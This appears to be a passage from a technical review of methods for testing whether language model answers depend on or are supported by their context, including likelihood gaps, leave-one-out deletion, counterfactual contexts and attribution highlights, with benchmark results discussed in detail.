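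| Word | Perplexity without the context | Perplexity with it |
|---|---|---|
| biochemist | 4,814 | 264 |
| computational | 7,117 | 294 |
| biologist | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| Mean | 3,978 | 186 |

The score is (3,978 − 186) / (3,978 + 186), or 0.91.

The two rare words mostly determine this result. The word "biologist" is easy to predict after "computational", with or without the context, and it has little effect because ConSens averages perplexities rather than their logarithms. The likelihood gap weights all three words equally and is about 2.0, compared with an r of about 3.1.

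The context describes work that makes it likely that Baker is a biochemist, although it never states this directly. That is enough for a high score, whether or not a strict rater would accept the claim.

Vankov and colleagues tested ConSens in three experiments, using Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for the scoring. They compared it with an LLM judge based on GPT-4 Turbo, which lists an answer's main points and calculates the share that the context supports, and with a measure of text similarity. These are the AUCs:

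| Experiment | What the score had to tell apart | ConSens | LLM judge | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers ChatGPT wrote with a Wikipedia excerpt and answers it wrote without one | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 2 | A full abstract and the same abstract without two key sentences, for the same answer | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 3 | Retrieved abstracts with and without the one the question came from, for the same answer | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

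The second and third experiments used 657 questions that GPT-4o wrote about biomedical abstracts. In the second, ConSens averaged 0.95 with the full abstract and 0.27 with the two sentences removed. This is the harder test of the two-way comparison because both contexts cover the same topic in nearly the same words. In the third, the software retrieved three abstracts for each question and removed them one at a time. Removing the abstract the question was written about gave the lowest score in 89% of cases, not counting the 12% in which the search had failed to retrieve it.

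A larger scoring model didn't help consistently. With Llama 3.1 70B, the AUC stayed at 0.92 in the first experiment and fell from 0.88 to 0.82 in the third. Comparing scores between documents also requires care, because a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in the ratio of the perplexities. If that ratio doubled in the Baker example, the score would rise only from 0.91 to 0.95.

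The researchers calculated these AUCs using labels based on how they built the examples rather than on human judgments of support. An answer that ChatGPT wrote without the excerpt counts as ungrounded even if the excerpt happens to support it. This labeling makes sense for testing whether an answer depends on the excerpt, but the AUCs don't show how well the method finds sentences that a rater would call unsupported.

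### Bouke's test on individual sentences

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, a single-author preprint, addresses that question. It covers three benchmarks:

- RAGTruth, with 600 summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data. It has 4,191 sentences, 534 of them unsupported.
- TofuEval, with 884 summaries of meetings. It has 2,415 sentences, 446 of them unsupported.
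- RAGBench, with 598 answers to factual questions. It has 2,951 sentences, 776 of them unsupported.

Bouke split each context into five chunks and calculated six signals for every sentence: the likelihood gap, three summaries of the leave-one-out drops, and two measures of how far the scoring model's predictions shifted. The first detector uses only the likelihood gap and needs no training. The second is a small classifier trained on all six signals plus the sentence's perplexity and length. Bouke kept 40% of the source documents for testing and gave every method the same sentences.

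The main scoring model was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, which produced these AUCs:

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Likelihood gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment model, chunk by chunk | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

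Asking a model whether the context supports a sentence worked considerably better than measuring how its probabilities changed. The judge also had 14 billion parameters, so its better result doesn't come from a larger model. The change in probability did beat perplexity measured only with the context, which had an AUC of 0.657 on RAGTruth.

Bouke tried five other scoring models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, only on RAGTruth. The gap's AUC ranged from 0.717 to 0.745 across all six models, so using a small scoring model lowers the AUC only slightly. The results on TofuEval and RAGBench each come from one scoring model.

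These AUCs are far below those of ConSens, even though both methods compare the same two runs. One likely reason is that the tasks differ. ConSens had to detect whole answers written without the context, or contexts that lacked the key text. An unsupported sentence in RAGTruth is usually part of an answer that mostly follows the context, and it shares the topic and vocabulary of the sentences around it.

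The gap for a whole answer can hide one unsupported sentence. When Bouke scored each sentence by the gap for its whole answer instead of its own gap, the AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.690 on RAGTruth, from 0.700 to 0.668 on TofuEval and from 0.603 to 0.535 on RAGBench.

Sentence scores also helped to find answers with at least one unsupported sentence. On RAGTruth, ranking answers by their lowest sentence gap gave an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.736 for the average gap. On TofuEval, the AUCs were 0.697 and 0.608. The improvement was too small to rule out chance on RAGBench, and on RAGTruth with the smaller scoring models.

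**Cost.** Bouke estimated the computation each method needs per sentence on RAGTruth, in billions of operations:

| Method | Operations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap, 1.5 billion parameters | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck with the whole context | 717 | 0.831 |
| Trained classifier, 14 billion parameters | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| LLM judge, 14 billion parameters | 20,376 | 0.853 |

The gap can therefore cost about one 47th as much as the judge, but only with the smallest scoring model, which has an AUC of 0.717, compared with 0.745 for the larger one. MiniCheck is the better choice for most purposes because it is far more accurate and costs less than twice as much as the cheapest gap. The gap's remaining advantage is that it needs no trained checker, which could matter for specialised documents or languages that existing checkers handle badly. All three benchmarks are in English, so that advantage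 is untested.

**Combining the signals with other checkers.** Adding the six signals to another method's score improved the weaker methods on RAGTruth:

| Method | AUC alone | AUC with the six signals |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, chunk by chunk | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.765 |
| AlignScore, chunk by chunk | 0.765 | 0.815 |
| MiniCheck, chunk by chunk | 0.792 | 0.832 |
| MiniCheck with the whole context | 0.831 | 0.832 |
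| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.844 |

With the signals, the version of MiniCheck that checks the context chunk by chunk did as well as the version that processes the whole context at once. The signals may compensate for splitting related evidence across chunks, though the experiment doesn't test this directly. They did not improve whole-context MiniCheck or the judge, and on TofuEval they lowered the judge's AUC from 0.881 to 0.851. On RAGBench, no method improved by more than chance could explain. Bouke tried only one way of combining the scores, so a better one might avoid the losses.

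For each sentence, the method returns the context chunk whose removal lowers the probability most. Three annotators checked 120 of these chunks and judged that 58% fully supported the sentence and 82.5% supported it at least partly. Their agreement on whether there was any support was high (kappa = 0.94). On a separate sample of 556 sentences, an automatic judge rated 88% of the returned chunks as at least partial support, compared with 16% of chunks picked at random from the same context.

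So a reader could use the returned chunk as a starting point, but not as a verified citation. These checks used only sentences that the benchmark had labelled as supported. For an unsupported sentence, the method still returns the chunk that had the largest effect.

Bouke attributes the weak result on RAGBench mainly to parametric knowledge, since removing the context has little effect on an answer's probability if the scoring model learned that answer in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because MiniCheck doesn't compare runs with and without the context, yet its AUC fell even further, from 0.831 on RAGTruth to 0.647 on RAGBench. RAGBench also has the longest contexts, and in 23% of cases the software cut off part of the text to fit a limit. Bouke doesn't measure how much this affected the scores.

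### Why dependence is not support

A context can support a sentence without affecting its probability much. For any token, the gap between its log-probabilities with and without the context can't be larger than −log p, where p is its probability without the context. If the scoring model already gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Germany, the gap can be at most 0.02, while for a number with a probability of 0.05 it can reach 3.0. A small gap correctly shows that the token's probability depends little on the context, but a detector that flags small gaps will also flag well-known facts that the context states word for word.

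Duplicated evidence can also make a supported sentence look independent of every source. Suppose the council's vote appears in both the minutes and a press release. Removing either one leaves the other, so both leave-one-out drops are close to zero, although removing both would lower the probability sharply. The likelihood gap doesn't have this problem because it removes the whole context at once.

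Cohen-Wang and colleagues list repeated information as a weakness of ContextCite as well. If m passages each contain the whole fact, removing one changes the answer's probability only if the software has also removed all the others, which happens in 1 of every 2ᵐ⁻¹ versions. Before the LASSO penalty, each copy would get that share of the full effect, which is half with two copies and an eighth with four. ContextCite would therefore give noticeable scores to two copies that leave-one-out misses, but with more copies the scores soon become too small to stand out.

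In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), 30 of 145 questions about single pages of visual documents concerned a fact that appeared more than once on the page. The paper also examines a filter for building test sets. The filter masks one part of the page at a time to find the part that most affects the answer's probability, and drops ambiguous cases. It kept 68% of the questions about facts that appeared once, but only 37% of those about repeated facts. Test sets built this way leave out many of the cases where removing one passage fails because the fact is repeated elsewhere, so they can make attribution methods look more reliable than they are.

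Abbas and colleagues found that removing text was also a poor guide to whether a claim came from the passages or from parametric knowledge. Leave-one-out had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and removing the whole context had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, which they ran on one model with 64 random removals per claim, had an AUC of 0.51. They explain that removing a passage withdraws its support for every possible answer at once. If another passage or the model's own knowledge supplies the same value, the answer's probability hardly falls, even if the model took the value from the removed passage.

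The opposite error occurs when the context makes a detail more likely without stating it. Suppose a medical record describes a heart attack but doesn't mention medication, and the summary says that the patient takes aspirin. The topic might raise the probability of "aspirin" from 0.001 to 0.05, which adds 3.9 to the sum. That is more than the correctly copied "8" adds in the council example, where the probability rose from 0.05 to 0.90, because "aspirin" started from a much lower probability.

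A misread fact can have the same effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If a model misinterprets a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the error but doesn't support it. Finding the sentence can help someone correct the answer, but only if they read it rather than treat a high score as confirmation.

The context doesn't strongly change the probability of every claim it contradicts, though. On RAGTruth, Bouke's trained classifier had an AUC of 0.777 for sentences that contradict the context and 0.770 for sentences that add details to it. A context that contradicts a sentence can make that sentence less probable, which gives a negative gap. Bouke suggests using the gap's sign to separate sentences that rely on the context from sentences that contradict it, but doesn't test this.

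Earlier sentences in an answer can also hide a later sentence's dependence on the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context contains the year of birth, but the scoring model can work out the age from the first sentence, without the context, so the second sentence has a small gap even though the context supports it. Deleting single sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

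### Whose dependence does the score measure?

The probabilities show how the context affects the scoring model, which may not be the model that wrote the answer. Suppose a large model gives the founding date of a small museum, which it learned in training, and a passage in the context happens to contain the same date. A small scoring model whose training data lacked the date will assign it a much higher probability with the passage than without it, even though the passage may have had no effect on the large model. This gap in the scoring model's training can help in finding unsupported claims, because its probabilities then depend on what the context contains. But it also makes the comparison an unreliable test of whether the original model used the context.

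Evaluators often have to use a separate model to score an answer. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that models available only through an online interface typically don't provide the probabilities of a fixed text. A separate scoring model lets anyone check such a model's answers, but the result measures how much the scoring model depends on the context, rather than the model that wrote the answer.

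Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, show how much the choice of substitute can matter. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answer 1,412 questions about natural hazards and infrastructure, using five retrieved abstracts per question. Their measure of *context utilization* works with claims instead of passages:

1. GPT-4o extracts a list of distinct claims from the abstracts.
2. A smaller model scores the fixed answer with all the claims in the prompt. Its confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.
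3. The software removes one claim at a time and records how far the confidence falls.
4. It averages the falls over all the claims.

Extracting distinct claims first eliminates exact repetitions, so less of the evidence is duplicated. Removing a single claim lowered confidence in the answer by only 1% to 2% on average, and the largest average drops for any answer were about 6% to 10%. These small averages don't necessarily mean that the answers didn't depend on the abstracts. Much of the retrieved material may have been irrelevant to the question, and when one claim is removed, related claims can still partly replace it.

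The agreement between scoring models was much less reassuring. Results from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models had correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with one another, but those from Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B had almost no correlation with them. An evaluator who chose Gemma would therefore have ranked the answers in an order almost unrelated to the one Llama or Qwen gave.

Shomee and colleagues check whether a model is suitable by comparing its confidence in an answer when it receives the extracted claims with its confidence when it receives the abstracts. The two should be similar because the claims summarise the abstracts. Across the answers, they correlated at 0.83 to 0.96 for Llama and the Qwen models but only 0.12 to 0.17 for the other two, which the researchers left out of their main results. Anyone who uses a substitute model could run the same check before trusting its scores, although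 passing it doesn't show that the substitute reacts as the original model did.

They also compared their scores with human ratings of 50 answers. The correlation was 0.43, slightly higher than the 0.35 between the two people who rated each answer. But the raters saw only the finished answer and its sources, so their ratings are closer to a test of whether the sources support the answer than of whether the answer depended on them.

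## Does the model answer differently when the context is removed or altered?

An evaluator can change the context and have the model answer again, instead of scoring a finished answer. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it works with models that are available only through an online interface. It also tests the model that wrote the answer rather than a substitute. But the new answer can differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the context.

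### Three ways to change the context

Suppose a model has read the council minutes and answered that the vote on the bridge was 8 to 3. The evaluator can ask again without the minutes, with minutes that give a false result, or with minutes that omit the vote.

| Change | New answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 8 to 3 | The model can produce the answer from parametric knowledge or by guessing |
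| No context | Another result, or a refusal | The original answer probably depended on the minutes |
| The minutes say 9 to 2 | 9 to 2 | The new answer depends on the minutes |
| The minutes say 9 to 2 | 8 to 3 | Parametric knowledge prevailed |
| Record of the vote deleted | 8 to 3 | Another passage, parametric knowledge or a guess supplied the answer |
| Record of the vote deleted | "The minutes don't say" | The original answer probably depended on the record |
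| Record of the vote deleted | Another result | The original answer probably depended on the record, and the model now fills the gap with an invention |

Replacing a fact in the context with a false value is the most informative change, because the context and the model's parametric knowledge then lead to different answers. If the model repeats its answer with the context removed, it can produce that answer without the context, but it may still have relied on the context the first time.

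Using a false value also has a drawback, because the model might follow accurate minutes but reject an implausible version, as happened with the larger date changes in the study by Abbas and colleagues.

### Corrected and spoiled answers

An evaluator usually runs such a test on many questions. In an invented case, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the context and 85 with it. The context seems to have helped with 25 questions, but the individual answers could look like this:

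| | Right with the context | Wrong with the context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the context | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong without the context | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Adding the context corrected 30 answers and spoiled 5. The total number of correct answers in each condition would be the same if the context had corrected 25 and spoiled none, or corrected 40 and spoiled 15, so the evaluator has to compare the two answers to each question. The five spoiled answers are worth checking, since the passage may have been wrong or the model may have misread it.

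A net gain in accuracy can understate how many answers changed. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) suppressed one word in each of a set of school maths problems and had the model solve them again. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points, but the final answer changed on 23% of the questions where they had suppressed a word.

Some answers will change by chance when the context is removed, because chatbots normally choose each token at random according to its probability. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, with or without the context. If we run it once each way, only one of the two answers will be correct about 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Over 100 such questions, we would expect the context to appear to correct about 21 answers and make another 21 wrong, even though it had no effect.

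*McNemar's test* checks whether the imbalance between corrected and spoiled answers is larger than chance would produce. With b corrected and c spoiled, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). For 30 and 5 this is 625/35, or about 17.9, far above the 3.84 that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time, so the context helped overall. The test doesn't show whether the context spoiled any particular answer, and all five spoiled answers could be due to chance.

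The evaluator can run each question several times with the original context and several times with it removed or altered, then compare how often the model is right. Comparing two sets of runs with an identical prompt also shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Jiang and colleagues repeated their runs five times on about 300 questions per dataset, and the standard deviation of the accuracy was mostly 2 points or less. A difference of one or two points between single runs on a set of that size therefore means little.

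The model may have used the context even for the 55 answers that were right both times. It may have read the answer in the context when it was present and recalled it when it was absent. The context may also have raised the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.95, which would rarely show in a single run. As in leave-one-out, deleting a fact may also have no effect if the context repeats it elsewhere.

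A changed answer doesn't prove that the model relied on the passage, because small, irrelevant edits can also change what a model writes. A useful control is to replace the passage with an unrelated one of similar length, or to delete a passage that the question doesn't need. If the answer changes just as often, the content of the original passage probably didn't cause the change.

### Contexts that contradict common knowledge

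*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had earlier tried to measure when models answer from the context rather than from what they learned in training. According to Ming and colleagues, it used language models to write contexts that conflict with the tested model's knowledge, which produces more coherent text than older methods that swapped single words.

To interpret such a preference, we need to know which source is right. A model that always follows the context will correct its own errors when the context is accurate and repeat the context's errors when it isn't. A developer who wants answers based strictly on a contract would want the model to always follow the context, but someone searching the open web might not.

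In *FaithEval*, Ming and colleagues explicitly told the model to use only the context. For about 1,000 of their 4,900 problems, they took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option. In one context, a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic, and early shipbuilders used magnetised wood.

Without a context, GPT-4o chose the scientifically correct option 96.3% of the time. When given invented evidence for a false option, it chose that option only 47.5% of the time, compared with 95% for people on a subset of the questions. Ming and colleagues present the change from 96.3% to 47.5% as a sharp decline, but a different answer is counted as correct in each condition. GPT-4o chose the false option on at most 3.7% of the questions without a context, so the invented evidence must have moved it to that option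 on at least about 44%. Its answers therefore clearly depended on the context, even though it often failed to follow it.

Some contexts may not have supported the false option clearly enough, since only 69% contained the exact wording of the answer. But the gap remained for most models when the researchers counted only those contexts.

Models can follow invented evidence much more readily when it isn't about basic science. For a different task, the researchers rewrote passages from ten reading datasets to support a new, false answer. Cohere's Command R model gave the false answer 88% of the time when it was given only the rewritten passage, and the original answer 81% of the time when it was given the original passage. The 47.5% for GPT-4o is therefore not a general rate at which models accept false contexts.

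FaithEval combines these rewritten passages with the originals to test whether a model notices a conflict. It has about 1,500 such problems, and the correct response is "conflict". In another 2,400 problems, GPT-4o removed the evidence for the answer from the passage, and the correct response is "unknown". These are the results for six of the 18 models:

| Model | Evidence removed: "unknown" | Two conflicting answers: "conflict" |
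|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 56% |
| Phi-3 medium | 7% | 4% |

The two best models nearly always recognised a conflict but answered about 40% of the questions whose evidence was missing. The score doesn't show whether a model answered correctly from parametric knowledge or invented the answer. Both break the instruction, but only invented answers would mislead a user about the facts.

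Scores also depend on how the software recognises "unknown". A more lenient check, which accepts phrases such as "no information" or just the word "not", raises Phi-3 medium's score from 7% to 25%, but adds less than one percentage point for GPT-4o and Claude. Some of Phi-3's gain may come from answers that contain "not" but don't mean "unknown".

Telling a model to look for conflicts can also make it less accurate on passages that contain none. With that instruction, Claude's accuracy on these passages fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. An evaluator who tests only altered contexts would miss this drop.

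The tested models date from September 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

### Long answers and the position of a fact

When the answer is a single name or number, it is easy to see whether it changed, but a long answer can draw on the context in one sentence and on the model's parametric knowledge in the next. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) therefore split answers into atomic claims and used an entailment model to count how many the context supported.

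Six models received between 0 and 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article, with the prompt "With this information, tell me about [Topic]." For most models, the share of claims in English that the context supported levelled off at around 70% to 75%. For the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3 235B, it reached only about 55%. Telling Llama 3.2 90B to use only the context raised its share from 70% to 76%.

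The researchers also measured how much of each quarter of the context appeared in the answer. The first quarter contributed the most and the last the least in all three languages they tested (English, Spanish and Danish). Shuffling the sentences for 450 questions changed this pattern by only about 5%, which suggests that it doesn't arise mainly because Wikipedia puts the most important facts first. The researchers suspect that training gives models a bias towards early text, but a model that works through the context in order and stops at a normal answer length would produce the same pattern.

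These scores measure only whether the context supports a claim, so the model may still have drawn a supported claim from what it learned in training. The researchers could have estimated how often this happens by checking the answers written without any context against the full article.

A smaller experiment with altered contexts comes closer to testing dependence. For 20 topics, they swapped the names of people and places so that all 20 sentences were false:

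| Model | Supported by the true context | Supported by the false context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73% | 68% |
| o3 | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55% | 53% |

A model is unlikely to produce the swapped names from parametric knowledge, so most claims in the second column probably depended on the context. Tao and colleagues emphasise that the share fell for every model and suggest that models rely less on false information, but the small size of the drop seems more important. With 20 topics and randomly sampled answers, a difference of two or three points could also be noise.

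When half the sentences were true and half false, all six models had a higher share when the true half came first. This fits the bias towards early text, since a model given false sentences first has more of them to reject.

### Deleting one piece of evidence

Removing the whole context changes the task completely, so it can't show which part mattered. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, instead deleted a single example from puzzles set by the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each of the 53 puzzles gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new phrases.

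To predict which deletion would do the most harm, they defined a *Question Damage Score*. Let U(j) be the set of words that occur in example j and in no other example, and let W(q) be the words that appear in question q or its official answer. Then

D_Q(j) = the number of questions q for which W(q) and U(j) have at least one word in common

A score of 0 means that every word the questions need also occurs elsewhere. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above 0. The researchers made one version of each puzzle without its highest-scoring example and another without a random example. In March 2026 they gave these to three models, with instructions to answer "N/A" if the examples were insufficient. The scores are the average share of exactly correct answers:

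| Model | All examples | Random example deleted | Highest-scoring example deleted | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% | 24% | 29% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 70% | 66% | 27% |

The models relied on the examples as a whole, since their scores fell by half or more without them. Removing one example had little effect on the average score, partly because it affects only some of a puzzle's questions. Only Gemini's drop after the targeted deletion was statistically significant.

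The models also rarely abstained. The deletion led Claude to abstain on 21 of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini on 2 and GPT-5.4 on none. Of Claude's abstentions, 10 followed random deletions and 11 followed targeted ones, so they don't seem to reflect how much information was missing.

Majmudar and Filatova highlight 21 puzzles where Gemini, acting as a judge, rated the altered version as no longer solvable, yet scored at least as well on it as on the original. One possible explanation they suggest is that Gemini had memorized the published answers.

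The Pali puzzle shows how a model could do this without remembering anything. Only one example in the puzzle contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and the researchers count two questions as unanswerable without that example. One asks for the English translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*. The puzzle separately gives the words for king, village and god, so a solver who has never seen *hoti* can still guess "The king is the god of the village." The other question requires the solver to write *hoti*, which the remaining examples don't reveal. Gemini scored 0.88, or seven out of eight questions, both with and without the example. Without it, Gemini must have answered at least one of the two questions correctly, but that could have been the translation into English, which can be guessed.

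Some of the other puzzles are in languages that Gemini presumably knows. It answered everything correctly in Swedish and Welsh, even without the highest-scoring example. Knowing a language is parametric knowledge, but it doesn't require any memory of the puzzle.

In 14 of the 21 puzzles, the score stayed the same. The researchers take this to mean that the model's answers were identical, but the score would also stay the same if the model corrected one answer and got another wrong that it had previously got right. In one of these 14 puzzles, Gemini got everything wrong both times. In the other seven, the score rose after the deletion, for example from 0.70 to 0.90 for Cherokee. Each version was run only once, so some of these increases may be noise, and they may come from questions that didn't need the deleted example. Several runs per question, with separate scores for the damaged questions,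 would give much stronger evidence.

### Citations added after the fact

Repeating a question with altered documents can reveal some cases of post-rationalisation, where a model attaches a citation to an answer it already had. Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and cites document 3. The evaluator changes the year to 1938 in every document that mentions it and asks again, as Abbas and colleagues did with their dates. If the model still writes 1932 and cites document 3, the year can't have come from that document, which now says 1938.

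Deleting document 3 is less conclusive. The model may repeat the year and cite document 5 instead, which could mean that it picks its citations after settling on an answer. But if document 5 also contains the year, the model may have taken it from there. The evaluator can rule this out by deleting every document that contains the year. If the model still gives 1932 and cites a document that doesn't mention it, the citation is wrong and the remaining context doesn't support the answer.

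Even a clear result applies only to the answer given with the altered documents. A model that ignores 1938 in those documents may still have taken 1932 from the original ones, which matched its parametric knowledge. Over many questions, the test can estimate how often a system relies on parametric knowledge, but it can't establish the origin of a particular citation with certainty.

A citation that a model adds after writing a claim can still be useful. If document 3 does support the year, a reader can check the claim there. But a model that doesn't take its claims from the documents may also cite them for claims they don't support.

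### Does a model's own account match the test?

It would be much easier to ask the model which parts of the context it used. Jiang and colleagues compared such accounts with the effect of removing words. They studied four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families, as the models reasoned step by step:

1. The software deletes one earlier word from the model's reasoning and leaves everything else in place.
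2. If the most probable next word changes, and the change involves the word the model actually wrote, the deleted word counts as a "pivot word".
3. The same model sees the problem and its reasoning with the pivot word marked, and answers yes or no to whether deleting it would change the next word.

In one example, the next word was "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. Without an earlier "and", its probability fell to 8.5%, so "significant" became the most probable word at 12.1%. When asked, the model predicted no change.

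The Qwen models wrongly predicted no change for 31% to 80% of pivot words, depending on the model and dataset, and the Gemma models for 11% to 46%. Larger models weren't consistently better. In a second test, the researchers removed words from the question and measured the change in the probability of the whole response. The models wrongly classified 9% to 68% of the words that mattered as having no influence. Part of this may be due to the prompt, which described common function words as almost always filler.

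A model's account may still have some value despite these results. People who reviewed 150 pivot words whose influence a model had denied agreed that 87% were unnecessary for the reasoning. The models' answers may reflect whether a word should matter, while the test measured whether it changed the outcome. As the "and" example shows, a word that contributes nothing to the argument can still change the outcome when two continuations are almost equally probable.

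The experiment with the maths problems also suggests that the models' judgements are useful. When the researchers suppressed the most influential word in each question, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 72% to 44%, probably because that word was often a number it needed. When they instead suppressed the most influential word that the model had called irrelevant, accuracy rose from 72% to 81%.

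A model may be fairly good at identifying the evidence a problem requires, but its account of what influenced its output needs an independent test. The researchers couldn't test closed commercial models because their method requires access to a model's internal data.

### Testing explanations of context use

Software can also highlight the words that supposedly influenced an answer. To check these highlights, we need cases where we know which source the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, created such cases by giving models contexts that contradict what they have learned. For example, a model without context completes the sentence "Newport County A.F.C. is headquartered in" with "Newport". If it answers "Ankara" after reading a passage that places the football club there, it must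 have used the passage. When the context includes a second passage that names Calgary, the answer also shows which passage the model used.

They tested four methods on five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters:

- Feature ablation blanks out one token at a time and measures how far the score of the answer falls.
- Integrated gradients estimates each token's effect from the model's internal derivatives.
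- The attention method highlights the tokens to which one influential attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens, gives the most weight.
- MechLight, the researchers' own method, picks the head that most favours the given answer over its rival and highlights the tokens that this head attends to.

A good set of highlights should let us predict whether the answer came from the context. In the single-passage test with a contradicting context, feature ablation's scores for the top five tokens typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about this, and MechLight's removed about 17%. The other two methods removed only about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed about 25% and feature ablation 18%.

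All four methods did worse as the context got longer. Feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to highlight the later passage, while the other two methods tended to highlight the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the passages.

MechLight performed best overall, but it had the advantage of choosing its head according to which of the two candidate answers the model gave. In these tests, the model's answer already reveals whether it used the context. In this form, the method requires users to know both candidate answers, and users who know them could often identify the source just by reading the output.

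### Contrastive evaluation in translation

Researchers sometimes call a comparison with and without the context "contrastive", but the term has an older meaning in machine translation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the context stays the same and the translation changes. The model scores several translations that differ in one word, and it passes if it gives the correct one the highest probability.

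When "I bought a table. It was heavy." is translated into German, the second sentence should be "Er war schwer", because the German word for table, *Tisch*, is masculine. The evaluator also scores "Sie war schwer" and "Es war schwer", which use the feminine and neuter pronouns. All three are grammatical, and only the first English sentence shows which one is right. ContraPro is a set of such tests for English-to-German translation, and LCPT is one for English to French. In another set, ctxPro, the model originally wrote its own translation, and the evaluator then checked whether it contained the expected word.

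Maka and colleagues used these sets to study attention heads in four language models. The average attention a head gave to a relevant word didn't necessarily indicate how much that head helped the translation. This is another reason not to treat attention as a reliable guide to what a model used.

A high score on a contrastive set suggests that a model uses the context, but a model can get some items right without it. For example, if the three German pronouns were correct equally often, a model that always preferred "es" would score 33%. To measure how much the model depends on the context, the evaluator would have to score the same versions again without the first sentence and count how often the model's choice changes.

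## Which errors does each method catch or miss?

Suppose a museum publishes the notice "Our Marie Curie exhibition drew 12,000 visitors. Born in Kraków, Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize." The birthplace is wrong; Curie was born in Warsaw. A model receives the notice and answers a question about the exhibition with five claims. The table gives the verdict each of the three methods should return. The likelihood gaps are predicted, not measured.

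| Claim | Careful rater | Wikidata lookup | Predicted likelihood gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exhibition drew 12,000 visitors | Supported: the notice states it | Unverifiable: Wikidata is unlikely to cover the exhibition | Large: a model couldn't guess the number |
| Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize | Supported: the notice states it | Confirmed, if the query compares all the winners | Small to moderate: models know this already |
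| She was born in Kraków | Supported: the notice states it | Conflicting: Wikidata gives Warsaw | Large: "Kraków" is improbable without the notice |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | Absent: the notice mentions only one | Confirmed: physics in 1903, chemistry in 1911 | Small: models know this already |
| Admission was free | Absent: the notice doesn't mention prices | Unverifiable | Small, but perhaps raised by the topic |

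The birthplace is simple to look up because a person has only one. For the two prizes, the software has to recognise that the physics and chemistry awards are both Nobel Prizes and count them. The claim about the first woman is harder to check because it depends on everyone else who has won. The query has to list all the women who have won a Nobel Prize and sort them by date, which works only if the list is complete for the early years. A program that looks for one matching triple would return "unverifiable" for this claim.

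### How certain are the predicted gaps?

Liu and Chu (2026) provide some evidence for these predictions in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*. They measured the same kind of gap in 26 open models by putting a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and checking how much more probable that sentence became as a reply. The gain averaged about 2.0 per token across six of the models. False sentences such as "Tokyo is part of France" also became more probable, so the notice's mistake about Kraków should too.

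Part of the gain in a claim's probability when the model sees the context comes from the wording alone. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), even a random word placed before an unrelated question became a more probable answer. The claim that Curie was the first woman to win could therefore have a moderate gap between its probabilities with and without the context if the answer copies the notice's sentence, even though the model already knows the fact.

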